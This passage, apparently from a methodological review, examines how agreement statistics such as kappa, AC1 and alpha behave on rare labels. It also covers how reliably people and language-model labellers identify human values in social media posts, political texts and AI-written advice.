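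A good kappa for all values combined may tell readers little about agreement on rare ones. Menzner and Leidner show that the combined coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for single labels. A label that annotators use in a share p of cases has weight 2p(1 − p), so a value marked in half of all responses counts about 25 times as much as one marked in 1%. Rare values are often the ones a developer worries about. Huang and colleagues, for instance, used labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, to trace attempts to get around Claude's safeguards.

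### Alternatives to kappa

Kappa falls when labels are lopsided, which some statisticians regard as a defect and call the kappa paradox. In the most extreme case, one labeller says yes to everything. If the other says yes to 95% of the responses, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets in which one of two annotators always chose the majority label. If both labellers always give the same label, the formula divides zero by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026) therefore gives no kappa for a group of papers that all carry the same label by design.

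The best-known alternative is AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet. If labellers apply a yes/no label in a share p of cases, the kappa family estimates chance agreement as roughly p² + (1 − p)², while AC1 uses 2p(1 − p). For the rare value in the table, this lowers estimated chance agreement from 88.7% to 11.3% and gives an AC1 of 0.91. A simpler measure, PABAK, fixes chance agreement at 50% and gives 0.84 for both values. The choice of measure makes a large difference in real data too. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators judged the answer complete in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846.

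However, AC1 can be high for rare values even when labellers guess. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who said yes at random 20% of the time. The kappa-type coefficient was close to zero, as it should be for guessing, but AC1 averaged 0.53. At the 6% rate in the table, labellers who marked responses at random would have an AC1 of 0.87. The two labellers in the example scored 0.91, so AC1 barely distinguishes them from guessers.

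Menzner and Leidner do not choose between AC1 and kappa. They cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than kappa did, and Vach and Gerke's argument that AC1 measures something different and so cannot replace kappa. They advise researchers to choose a main measure in advance and to publish the raw agreement and the frequency of every label beside it. They also point out that agreement on absence is sometimes valuable, as when aircraft engineers work through a checklist of possible defects and tick almost none.

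For value labels, the four counts in the table are more informative than any coefficient calculated from them. They show that when one labeller marked the rare value, the other agreed a third of the time, compared with 92% for the common value. If a study reports only one number for a rare value, kappa is a safer choice than AC1, which may be high mainly because the value is rare.

### Independent labelling and approval

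Any agreement statistic can describe only the decisions that people made. In independent labelling, people read a response and choose labels without seeing anyone else's, while in approval they judge whether the labels a model has already assigned are acceptable.

In *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of AI-written hospital summaries, two clinicians sorted 300 sentences from patients' notes by whether the summary included them directly, was related to them indirectly or was unrelated to them. Neither saw the other's labels or those of the labelling model, GPT-5-mini. The clinicians agreed with each other on 81.0% of the sentences (weighted kappa 0.647). The model's labels matched one clinician's on 70.7% (kappa 0.454) and the other's on 68.7% (kappa 0.414). Because the clinicians worked independently, their agreement is a standard for judging the model, which fell clearly short of it.

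Huang and colleagues validated their value labels with a method closer to approval. Six reviewers examined the results for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and allowed to be used for research. The reviewers thought of the values they would have named themselves, then checked whether the model's list covered those values well and whether the inferences in its reasoning went too far or not far enough. They rated the output as matching human judgement in 98.8% of cases (±3.3 percentage points).

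That figure corresponds to 79 of 80 conversations and is strong evidence that the labels were seldom absurd. The reviewers also considered whether values were missing, so the check could have caught obvious omissions, which approving the listed values alone would not do. But they gave one verdict on each whole list, so a list could pass with a questionable label in it or a minor value missing. Reviewers who can see a plausible list may also find it hard to say what they would have written without it.

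The reviewers also approved 98.8% of the results from the narrow prompt for explicitly stated values, so a researcher can't use a high approval rate to decide whether to report the broad profile or the narrow one.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test agreement between reviewers. Six reviewers with quite different ideas of "transparency" could all have approved the same lists. Approval rates were lower for users' values (93.8%) and for how strongly Claude supported those values (90.0%). Reviewers had trouble telling mild support from strong.

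A sample of 80 is also far too small to test most of the labels. A value that appears in 0.04% of conversations would occur in such a sample 0.03 times on average. The 98.8% therefore mostly describes common values such as helpfulness and clarity, and gives almost no information about any particular rare value.

### A classifier for medical values

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. After a filter removed sentences that only restated the case, GPT-4.1-mini labelled each remaining sentence of the advice with any of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

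To check the labels, the researchers drew two responses for each dilemma, which gave 1,119 sentences. Two reviewers marked each sentence's labels as correct or incorrect without seeing each other's verdicts. One reviewer approved 955 of the 1,116 sentences they judged (85.6%), and the other approved 957 of 1,119 (85.5%). They gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the sentences both judged. At those approval rates, chance would produce about 75% agreement, so kappa is about 0.71. The reviewers evidently had a similar idea of what made a label wrong.

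In the rejected labels, GPT-4.1-mini had sometimes attached a value to a routine follow-up plan, a prognosis or a legal fact, or treated a mention of compassion or dignity as one of the four principles. Such errors matter more than a 14% rejection rate suggests, because the study's coverage scores record only whether a response mentions a value at all. Each response contributed about eleven sentences to the check, and one false label among them can be enough to count a value as mentioned. The study found that models usually acknowledge the values on both sides of a dilemma, but these errors could have somewhat inflated that result.

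The reviewers did not look for missing labels, so they had little reason to reject the 184 sentences that had no labels. This makes those sentences hard to interpret. If both reviewers approved all 184, the approval rate for sentences with labels was about 83%.

A different part of the same study suggests how much seeing the labels can matter. Each dilemma has two possible recommendations, and a table of eight entries records whether each one promotes, violates or is neutral towards each principle. Physicians who saw a model's draft of this table while reviewing the dilemmas revised it in only 36% of the 50 cases. Later, eight physicians filled in the tables without seeing the original entries. They matched 70% of those entries, an average of more than two differences per table, and pairs of them agreed on 59.0% of entries (alpha 0.527). Most disagreements were over whether a principle was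 involved at all, not whether it was promoted or violated. The gap between the two groups' results is large enough that an approval rate should not stand in for independent agreement, but it doesn't measure the effect of seeing the labels, because the groups had different tasks and the earlier reviewers could reject a poor case outright.

Approval rates can also be high because one text may have several acceptable labels. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians both rated a model's label for a health question as reasonable in 92 to 95% of cases. When two language models had given different labels, the physicians could prefer one or accept both, and they never rejected both. Kappa between the physicians was only 0.00 to 0.18. The paper attributes the low kappa to the kappa paradox and describes the agreement as genuine consensus, which is plausible because the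 disagreements were between adjacent scores. But the physicians rejected so few labels that the data cannot show whether they would agree on which labels are bad.

### Why approval cannot measure omissions

The approval rate estimates precision, the share of assigned labels that are right. It does not measure recall, the share of the values present that the labeller found. If a response expresses security, autonomy, honesty, prudence and care, but the labeller records only security, a reviewer who checks that label will approve it, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

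Missing labels can make two equally honest models look different. Suppose a blunt model and a tactful model each express honesty in 40 of 100 responses. The labeller marks honesty in 36 of the blunt model's responses and 18 of the tactful model's, with no false labels. Reviewers who check only the assigned labels will approve all 54, but the profiles will show 36% honesty for the blunt model and 18% for the tactful one, because checking assigned labels doesn't detect missing ones.

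To find omissions, people have to read responses that the labeller left unmarked and decide for themselves whether the value is there. This takes a lot of reading when the value is rare. If a value is present in 1% of responses and the labeller misses it in half of those, only about one in 200 unmarked responses contains it.

### Repeatable and still biased

Labelling models make it easy to replace human checks with repeated runs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested how useful such repetition is. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 labelling models, which they call judges, on three sets of paired responses. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The judges chose the better response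 in each pair rather than labelling values, but choosing which response favours a value uses the same pairwise format.

The researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the human labels, and for 17 of the judges they repeated the comparisons three to five times. They presented pairs in both orders to see whether a judge favoured a position.

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than its percentage agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, matched the experts on 84.9% of pairs but had a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

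Chance correction explains only part of the drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to it. With three equally common verdicts (one response wins, the other wins, or they tie), chance agreement is a third, and 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the percentage leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them. Suppose experts call a quarter of all pairs ties, and a judge never does but is right on 85% of the rest. Its agreement over all pairs is then 64% and its kappa 0.42, close to the reported values. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the drop is 10 points, close to the 9 that chance correction alone would cause. The high percentage on MT-Bench therefore mainly hides how differently judges and people handle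 near-equal responses, and small value differences produce many such pairs.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 between its own runs, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.988. These two judges also had the strongest position bias. Reversing the order of the responses changed Qwen's verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench pairs and 37% of the JudgeBench pairs.

Repeating a run with the responses in the same order cannot reveal this bias, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. A researcher comparing models' values who always put the newer model's response in the favoured position would find a shift toward the value being tested on every run.

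A highly repeatable judge can also have little position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of 0.958 between runs and changed its verdict on only 4% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers changed. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which favours repeatability because a model then chooses its most probable output nearly every time. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at that setting but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

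A judge's agreement with people on one task was also a poor predictor of its agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A labelling model that did well at picking the better answer still needs a separate test on the values it will label.

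## How far human readers agree about expressed values

Researchers usually test a labelling model against people, so how much people agree with one another sets the standard. That agreement varies widely. It was low when members of the public labelled social media posts, moderate when trained experts labelled political texts, and high when two annotators labelled advice from a language model.

### The public and social media posts

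For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected 32,370 annotations from 1,079 Americans on 5,211 posts from the social network X. After completing training examples and passing a short test, each reader scored 30 posts from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values in Schwartz's later list. A typical post had six readers.

To compare two readers of a post, the researchers ranked the 19 values by each reader's scores and calculated how closely the rankings matched. This measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between two readers was 0.201. It was slightly higher, at 0.260, between one reader and the average scores of everyone else who had rated the post.

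Epstein and colleagues call the measure extremely conservative, for two main reasons. First, if two readers each give one point to a single value and zero to the rest, but pick different values, their correlation is slightly negative even though 17 of their 19 scores match. The low correlation seems fair, because all 17 matches are on values that neither reader saw in the post. The second reason is more serious, because the correlation can't be calculated for a reader who gives every value zero. The study therefore leaves out pairs who agreed that a post expresses no values.

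The rating procedure may also have lowered agreement. Readers started with broad groups of values and saw the individual values in a group only if they had marked that group. A single disagreement about a broad group could therefore set all of one reader's scores in that group to zero.

A reader's score differed from the average of the other readers' scores by 1.11 points on the scale. The gap was 1.62 points for caring and 0.41 for personal security. The smaller gap may not mean that readers are any better at recognising personal security. Their average score for it was only 0.63 even in posts that GPT-4o had rated highly on it, so most readers probably gave zero.

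The researchers then tried to predict each reader's scores. Without extra training, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.165 with individual readers' scores, slightly lower than another reader's scores would have. After training on the average scores of 600 posts with high agreement, its correlation rose to 0.294.

To fit the predictions to individuals, Epstein's team had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and picked the 25 combinations of post and value that best captured the differences between them. Every reader in the main study answered a question about each combination, and a statistical model combined the answers with the trained GPT-4o's scores. This raised the correlation to 0.334.

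That is 66% higher than the agreement between two readers, but about three quarters of the improvement over the untrained GPT-4o came from learning the average reading. Fitting to individual readers added 0.04. Some of that 0.04 may have come from the statistical model's extra training data, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no version without the personal answers.

### Experts and political texts

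Earlier research on values in text mostly aimed for a single answer. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) had three crowd workers label each of 4,780 new arguments for the 2023 ValueEval competition. They answered yes or no for each of 54 values, giving 774,360 judgments. The organisers rechecked 727 arguments, including those where software that weighs annotators' answers was about evenly split between yes and no. They then published one combined set of labels for the competition, which did not show where the workers had disagreed.

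In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) instead recruited specialists in values research for the 2024 round. Sixty-six annotators labelled 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, containing 74,231 sentences. Before starting, they studied a guide, practised on flashcards of increasing difficulty and all labelled the same political speech. Team leaders met every week to settle difficult cases and added the decisions to the guide.

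Even so, alpha was only 0.546 for Schwartz's ten values and 0.486 for the 19, both below the common minimum of 0.667. Merging the 19 values into ten removes disagreements over fine distinctions, such as whether a text expresses personal or societal security. This raised alpha by only 0.06, so those distinctions were probably not the main source of disagreement.

These alpha figures measure only how far experts agreed on which value a passage expresses once both had found one. The experts chose which passages to mark, and the researchers compared two labels only if the marked passages overlapped by at least half their words. If one expert saw security in a sentence and the other marked nothing, the case did not count. Agreement on the whole task, including which passages to mark, was probably lower.

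The training's effect is hard to judge because no untrained group labelled the same texts. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agreement among experts is usually only 0.10 to 0.11 points of alpha higher than among lay annotators. Agreement within each language also stayed about the same throughout the project, despite the weekly meetings. It ranged from 0.367 for the German team to 0.696 for the Greek team, although both had the same training. Each team read different texts, so the gap may come from the material or from the teams' habits.

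Senior experts then curated the labels. They kept identical annotations, and where annotators differed they chose a label, adjusted the passage or deleted the annotation. This produced one consistent set of labels, but it doesn't mean the experts had come to agree. The alphas measure agreement before curation, and the study gives no equivalent figure for two curators working independently.

The curated labels still produce sensible averages. A model trained on them detected the most tradition in conservative parties' manifestos and the most concern for nature in ecological parties' manifestos. Moderate agreement on single passages can evidently be enough to compare groups that differ this much.

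### Why readers disagree

Many texts express several values, and readers notice different ones. One post in Epstein's study describes an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One reader focused on the gratitude and saw caring and dependability, while another focused on the player's success and saw achievement. Two of Scharfbillig's experts labelled a plan to bring in more qualified drivers to get children safely to school differently. One chose concern for others, a form of universalism, and the other chose societal security.

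Neighbouring values are also hard to separate. The labelling prompt in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) gives conformity as the correct label for the example "Your parents expect this, and respecting those expectations matters here." But the definitions the researchers used to write their test dilemmas list family expectations under tradition, the value next to conformity on Schwartz's circle, so a reader could defend either label.

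Other disagreements arise because the text only implies a value. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. All its readers saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they were divided on humility, which the post expresses only if it is also a reminder not to judge too quickly.

In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), annotators labelling Dutch residents' comments on energy policy agreed well on a comment's topic but much less on its values, sentiment or emotion. A comment usually states its topic, but readers have to infer the rest. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that students labelling evaluative language in TED talks did not reach high agreement even after a semester of practice. It also cites research on film reviews in which annotators agreed least about implicit evaluations.

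Readers' own values may affect which values they see in a text. In Epstein's study, for eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value predicted whether they found it in a post. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. Republicans were also more likely to see humility and hedonism, among other values. Scharfbillig's team found only weak, unsystematic links between annotators' values and their labels. Training may have reduced the effect, or 66 annotators may have been too few to detect it.

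Culture can affect agreement between readers because people in different cultures associate the same value with different actions. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a study in which Brazilians linked protecting the environment with saving water, while people in Britain linked it with recycling. A British reader might therefore take advice to have shorter showers as a tip for saving money. The existing data provide little evidence of how often this happens, because Epstein's readers were all American and each team in the nine-language corpus labelled texts in its own language.

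### Why two annotators agreed so well

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen studied whether language models act on the values they claim to hold. Two annotators independently read 240 texts that GPT-4o had written in response to dilemmas. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they recorded whether the text encouraged it, discouraged it, discussed it neutrally or did not express it. Their kappa was 0.81. For presence or absence alone, the paper reports 0.75 in its main text and 0.81 in an appendix.

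| Study | Readers | Texts | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 1,079 members of the public | social media posts | a score from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values | average correlation 0.20 |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | 66 experts | news articles and manifestos | mark a passage and choose from 19 values | alpha 0.49, or 0.55 for ten values |
| Rakshit and colleagues | 2 annotators | GPT-4o's responses to dilemmas | absent, encouraged, discouraged or neutral, for each of ten values | kappa 0.81 |

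The three statistics are not directly comparable, but the tasks also differ in ways that would affect agreement.

One difference is that Rakshit's annotators judged a whole text and did not have to decide where a value began and ended. Scharfbillig's alpha already leaves out most disagreements about those boundaries, so this difference matters less. The content of the texts may matter more. Advice usually leads to a recommendation, which gives both annotators the same thing to judge, while a social media post may be a single line without context.

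The annotators also judged each value separately. Scharfbillig's experts could assign several values to a passage, but their guide encouraged them to pick the dominant one. Two experts who both see security and universalism in a passage may therefore pick different values, whereas two annotators who judge each value separately can both mark both as present.

Kappa can be low even when annotators make separate yes/no judgments. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three annotators judged whether particular values, rights and duties were relevant to a situation. Pairs of them agreed 90.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.073. Those two figures imply that annotators gave one of the two answers about 94% of the time, and kappa falls when labels are that unbalanced.

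Rakshit and colleagues report a single kappa for all ten values, which can overstate agreement if it pools the annotators' judgments across values. The labelling model assigned security to about 62% of GPT-4o's advice and hedonism to about 3%. Two annotators who ignored the texts and assigned values at random at such rates would have a pooled kappa of about 0.2, because both would assign the common values more often. But this would explain little of the result, since a pooled kappa of 0.81 would correspond to roughly 0.76 if calculated for each value separately.

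Strict definitions probably helped more. Rakshit's team refined them while calibrating the labelling model against the annotators. Benevolence, for example, does not cover general kindness, and hedonism does not cover reducing stress unless enjoyment is the main goal. Under the labelling prompt, a value also counts only if removing it would change the recommendation. If the annotators followed similar rules, they had fewer borderline cases to interpret, but their labels also have a narrower meaning, since a warm tone no longer counts as benevolence.

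The source of the texts may have made the task easier too, because one model wrote them all in response to dilemmas that GPT-4o had rewritten to bring out particular values. But text from a model is not always easy to label. The annotators in Pan's steering study had a kappa of only 0.41 when they compared model responses. In Rakshit's own project, two annotators judged whether 202 of the rewritten dilemmas suited the value they were meant to bring out, and their kappa was 0.53.

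No study has changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The strict definitions and separate judgments seem the most likely main causes, since neither expert training nor model-written text produced such high agreement elsewhere. The result also comes from only two readers, who may have developed shared habits that a third would not follow.

A labelling model's score therefore needs a human baseline from the same task. Rakshit's labelling model had a kappa of 0.62 against labels that two annotators had agreed on together. That is higher than the experts' alpha of 0.55 on political texts, but well below the 0.81 that people reached on the kind of text Rakshit's model labelled.

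### One correct label or several readings

Some researchers treat disagreement as error around a correct label. The ValueEval organisers combined their workers' answers for this reason. Curation in the nine-language corpus largely follows the same idea, though Scharfbillig and colleagues also accept that some disagreement reflects real ambiguity. Other researchers, often called perspectivists, treat disagreement as information about a population of readers. Epstein and colleagues take this view and argue that many posts have no single correct label.

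*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of disagreement over an argument in the ValueEval data, that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked the argument to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal chance. Another linked it to achievement and personal security, perhaps because such a system solves problems better. A majority vote would discard one of these readings, although neither is a careless mistake.

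The two views imply different limits on how well a labelling model can score. Suppose that every response has a correct yes/no label for security, and that each reader chooses it 80% of the time and errs independently. Two readers will then agree on 68% of responses. A perfect labelling model will match any one reader on 80% and the majority of three readers on about 90%. A model can therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another. Even a perfect model will score below 100%, because the labels used to test it contain errors.

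The same reasoning gives a rough limit for Epstein's posts. If readers differ only by random error, a perfect model would have a correlation of about 0.45 with a single reader, which is the square root of 0.201. This limit is probably too high, because the same assumptions predict a correlation of about 0.33 between one reader and the average of five others, while the study found 0.26 for groups of around that size.

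Suppose instead that 60 of 100 readers see security in a response, the other 40 do not, and all of them would answer the same way next week. A model that gives one label can match at most 60% of these readers, however well it is trained. A model that estimates the share of readers who see security can be exactly right. So can a model that predicts each reader separately, but only if readers are consistent. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* that even one person has a single correct answer only to the extent that they would give the same answer again.

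Sorensen's team also tested what best predicts an individual's ratings in tasks such as judging hate speech and moral questions. The person's earlier ratings generally predicted them best, followed by a written summary of their values. Demographic details added little, except in a survey of political opinions. None of these tasks was value labelling, but if the pattern holds there, a panel balanced by age and gender may still not represent the range of ways people interpret a text.

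Some evidence suggests that disagreement about values is more than random error. Homayounirad's team trained a model to predict from an argument alone whether annotators would agree about a value, and its precision was 0.84, compared with 0.53 for random guesses. Random slips would not be so predictable, but a confusing text could also cause predictable mistakes. The link between readers' own values and their labels is better evidence of lasting differences between people. However, fitting predictions to individuals helped only a little, which suggests that those differences are either modest or hard to capture with 25 questions.

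A more direct test would have the same readers label the same texts again some weeks later. Disagreements that persisted would reflect stable differences between readers, and those that changed would be closer to error. Neither Epstein's team nor Scharfbillig's reports such a test, so the share of each kind of disagreement is unknown.

A value profile can change considerably depending on whether the researcher uses the majority label or averages the readers' answers. Suppose 45% of readers see warmth in each response from one model, and 55% see it in each response from another. With majority labels, the first model's profile shows 0% warmth and the second's shows 100%. With averages, they show 45% and 55%.

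## How the choice of labelling model changes the labels

Researchers usually use one model to label a whole dataset, so any tendency in its labelling affects the entire value profile, whereas a human reader's habits affect only the texts that person reads.

### Recognising one value in a short text

Chetvergov and colleagues measured such habits with their 1,000 Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. They gave 21 model runs the same prompt, which listed the value names without definitions and asked for the three that best fitted the text, in order. The accuracy figures cover only 20 runs because the other gave a usable answer for only 58% of the texts.

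On average, the models put the reference value first for 68.3% of the texts and among their three choices for 89.2%. When the first choice was wrong, the reference value came second or third 68% of the time, while random picks would have included it 22% of the time. So the models often chose the reference value but ranked a similar one above it. They also differed widely in accuracy. The best, Gemma-4-26B, put the reference value first for 85.9% of the texts.

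Two people also labelled each text independently, with definitions and examples to consult. They chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts (kappa 0.58). A single annotator matched the reference label 78.1% of the time, more often than the average model but less often than Gemma. The reference labels came from two other language models, which may share some of Gemma's tendencies, so Gemma's higher score doesn't prove that it identifies values better than people do.

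Ambiguous texts explain little of the models' error rate. On the 611 texts where both annotators chose the reference value, the models averaged 70.6% accuracy, barely higher than on the full set. More than half of the models' errors were on these texts.

### Confusion between two values, or a favourite label?

A model that overuses the label "security" will apply it to texts about many other values. If it labels many conformity texts as security, the reason may therefore be this general overuse and not a specific confusion between the two values.

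To tell these apart, Chetvergov's team compared each model's errors with 10,000 random reshuffles of them. Each reshuffle kept the number of errors on each true value and the number of times the model used each wrong label, but assigned the wrong labels to the errors at random. If security makes up 30% of a model's wrong labels, it will also make up roughly 30% of the errors on conformity texts after reshuffling. Only a share well above that in the model's actual errors is evidence that it confuses conformity with security in particular.

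Confusions between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle made up 50.9% of the real errors but only 24.4% of the reshuffled ones. Of the 90 ways to mistake one of the ten values for another, eight occurred more often than in the reshuffled errors, both in the pooled data and consistently across models. Mistaking tradition for conformity had the largest excess, at 4.5 times the expected count.

Several of these confusions ran mostly in one direction:

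| Confusion | How often | The reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism read as benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity read as security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition read as conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation read as hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Only the last pair seems to have a blurred boundary, since a text about an exciting and enjoyable experience could fit either value. In the other three pairs, labels regularly shift in one direction, from one value to the other.

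The researchers also read 62 texts that at least half of the models had misread in the same way. In 23 of these, the largest group, the models had read concern for everyone as care for particular people. For example, they might read a demand for equal access as a story about charity. The prompt may have contributed, because it gave the models only the word "benevolence", which in everyday English means kindness to anyone. The annotators could look up Schwartz's definition, which covers only people close to oneself.

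### The effect on a profile

Suppose a model expresses each of the ten values 10% of the time. If the labeller mislabels 29.5% of universalism cases as benevolence and 2.9% of benevolence cases as universalism, the measured shares are 7.3% universalism and 12.7% benevolence, so benevolence looks 1.7 times as common as universalism. In the study, where the true shares were also equal but all other labelling errors counted too, universalism received 5.8% of the labels and tradition 6.7%.

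A single labelling model can be much less accurate than the average. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, so if universalism made up 10% of a profile, eight of those ten percentage points would move to benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of stimulation texts as hedonism. If both labelled the same responses, SOLAR's profile would show mostly stimulation and Granite's mostly hedonism.

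Merging the values into Schwartz's four broad groups removes only some of the errors. Confusing universalism with benevolence no longer matters, because both count as self-transcendence, but 55.5% of all errors were between values in different groups. The average profile overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0 and self-transcendence by 1.8.

A labeller's errors can distort a comparison between two models under study even when the same labeller is used for both. If one model expresses universalism in 20% of its responses and the other in 10%, and the labeller mislabels 29.5% of universalism responses as benevolence, the measured rates will be about 14% and 7%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to seven.

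### An easier test than ordinary text

The test texts were probably easier to label than most. ValueLlama, a model specialised in values, labelled a pool of about 70,000 texts, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled 43,165 of them again, with the option of answering "none". Chetvergov's team kept a text only if both models gave it the same value, which removed two thirds of the texts that both had labelled, and then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. GPT-4.1-mini's labels matched 58% of ValueLlama's power labels but only 23% of its universalism labels and 19% of its stimulation labels, so the filter removed a larger share of the texts for those two values.

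This gave the researchers fairly dependable reference labels but removed many hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that models might have agreed less on those cases. It compared 13 models with human coders. On texts that divided the human coders, the models agreed much less with a person and with one another. For most models, small changes to the prompt also altered the labels of these texts more often than the labels of other texts.

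With the same prompt, accuracy on unfiltered text would therefore probably be below 68%. Adding definitions to the prompt or allowing several labels might raise it. How well the result applies to an assistant's advice is uncertain, because 83% of the texts came from collections of sensitive or inappropriate messages.

### How closely models' ratings match people's

Two recent studies compared model and human ratings of values in AI-written advice and got quite different results. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) placed ten models in dilemmas where two of Schwartz's values conflict. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how closely each response resembled one from a person guided by a given value. Three students rated 150 responses in the same way. The average correlation was 0.75 between GPT-4o and a student, and 0.76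 between two students.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) had 51 people each rate ten responses on six of the 19 values, also on a scale from 1 to 6. The correlation between these 3,060 ratings and GPT-4o-mini's was only 0.48.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers calculated the correlations. Zhang's team correlated one rater with another for each value separately, so it did not matter if one student scored everything a point higher. Poole and Jahanbakhsh pooled the ratings of 51 people, and differences between generous and strict raters then count as disagreement. If such differences made up a quarter of the variation in human scores, a correlation of 0.75 would fall to 0.65. (Pooling can also push the figure up, because half of the rated values were ones that a classifier had marked as irrelevant to the dilemma,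 and a labeller gets credit simply for scoring those lower.)

The studies also used different kinds of responses. Zhang's pool included texts in which models had been told to argue for one side or criticise a value. Such texts produce very high and very low scores, which raise a correlation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used ordinary advice and advice steered by a prompt toward two chosen values. People rated the irrelevant values 3.2 on average and the targeted values 4.6, a narrow range on a six-point scale. The correlation was slightly higher for the steered responses (0.51) than for the ordinary ones (0.44), as expected if clearer emphasis makes agreement easier.

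GPT-4o-mini is also smaller than GPT-4o, and it answered a slightly different question from the human raters. It rated how far a text "reflects" a concept, while people rated how much emphasis the response placed on it. In Pan's three-wordings experiment, wording differences of about that size changed many verdicts. None of these explanations has been tested separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

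A correlation of 0.48 with one person could come from an excellent labeller or a mediocre one, depending on how well people agree with each other on the same task. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call it substantial, citing the moderate agreement among readers in Epstein's study of social media posts. If two people rating these responses correlated at 0.3, a model that reached 0.48 with one person would correlate at about 0.88 with the average of a very large panel. If people correlated at 0.76, as Zhang's students did, the model would correlate with the panel's average at only 0.55.

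Epstein's posts provide some evidence for the more favourable reading. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a labelling model on 4,503 of them and found that its typical error against the readers' average was 1.45 points, while a single reader's was 1.74. However, this measure squares the errors, so it penalises extreme scores heavily. A labeller can do well on it by staying near the middle of the scale, even if it often gets the order of the values wrong.

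Zhang's figures also hint that models share labelling tendencies. GPT-4o correlated at 0.80 with a second labelling model, Qwen3.6-plus, which is higher than its correlation with the students or the students' correlation with one another. This may only be because models make fewer random errors than students. But if all the raters measured the same thing and the two models were equally reliable, GPT-4o and a student should have correlated at about 0.78. The actual correlation was 0.75, which would fit a small shared tendency, though 150 responses are too few to establish one.

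### When capable models disagree

Labelling models can agree poorly with each other. In Pan's comparisons of steered responses, two labelling models had a kappa of only 0.39, lower than the 0.51 between one of them and people. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify synchronised behaviour, such as dancing or marching, in descriptions of rituals. Two human coders had an average kappa of 0.57, while the seven models averaged 0.23 among themselves. Some of the models were very small, and one of those marked almost every feature as present, which lowers the models' average.

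Larger models also disagree when a task requires interpretation. In their study of value conflicts, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three leading models of 2025 check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Checking compliance differs from labelling values, but both tasks involve applying an abstract description to a particular response. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as violating or possibly violating the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68 to 77% of the responses, and the judges' kappa was a modest 0.42.

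Claude was stricter overall, but this explains less than half of its disagreement with o3. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged plus others, the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of the responses. They actually disagreed on 32.5%, because o3 also flagged about 19% of the responses that Claude passed. Raising or lowering one judge's threshold could not correct for this.

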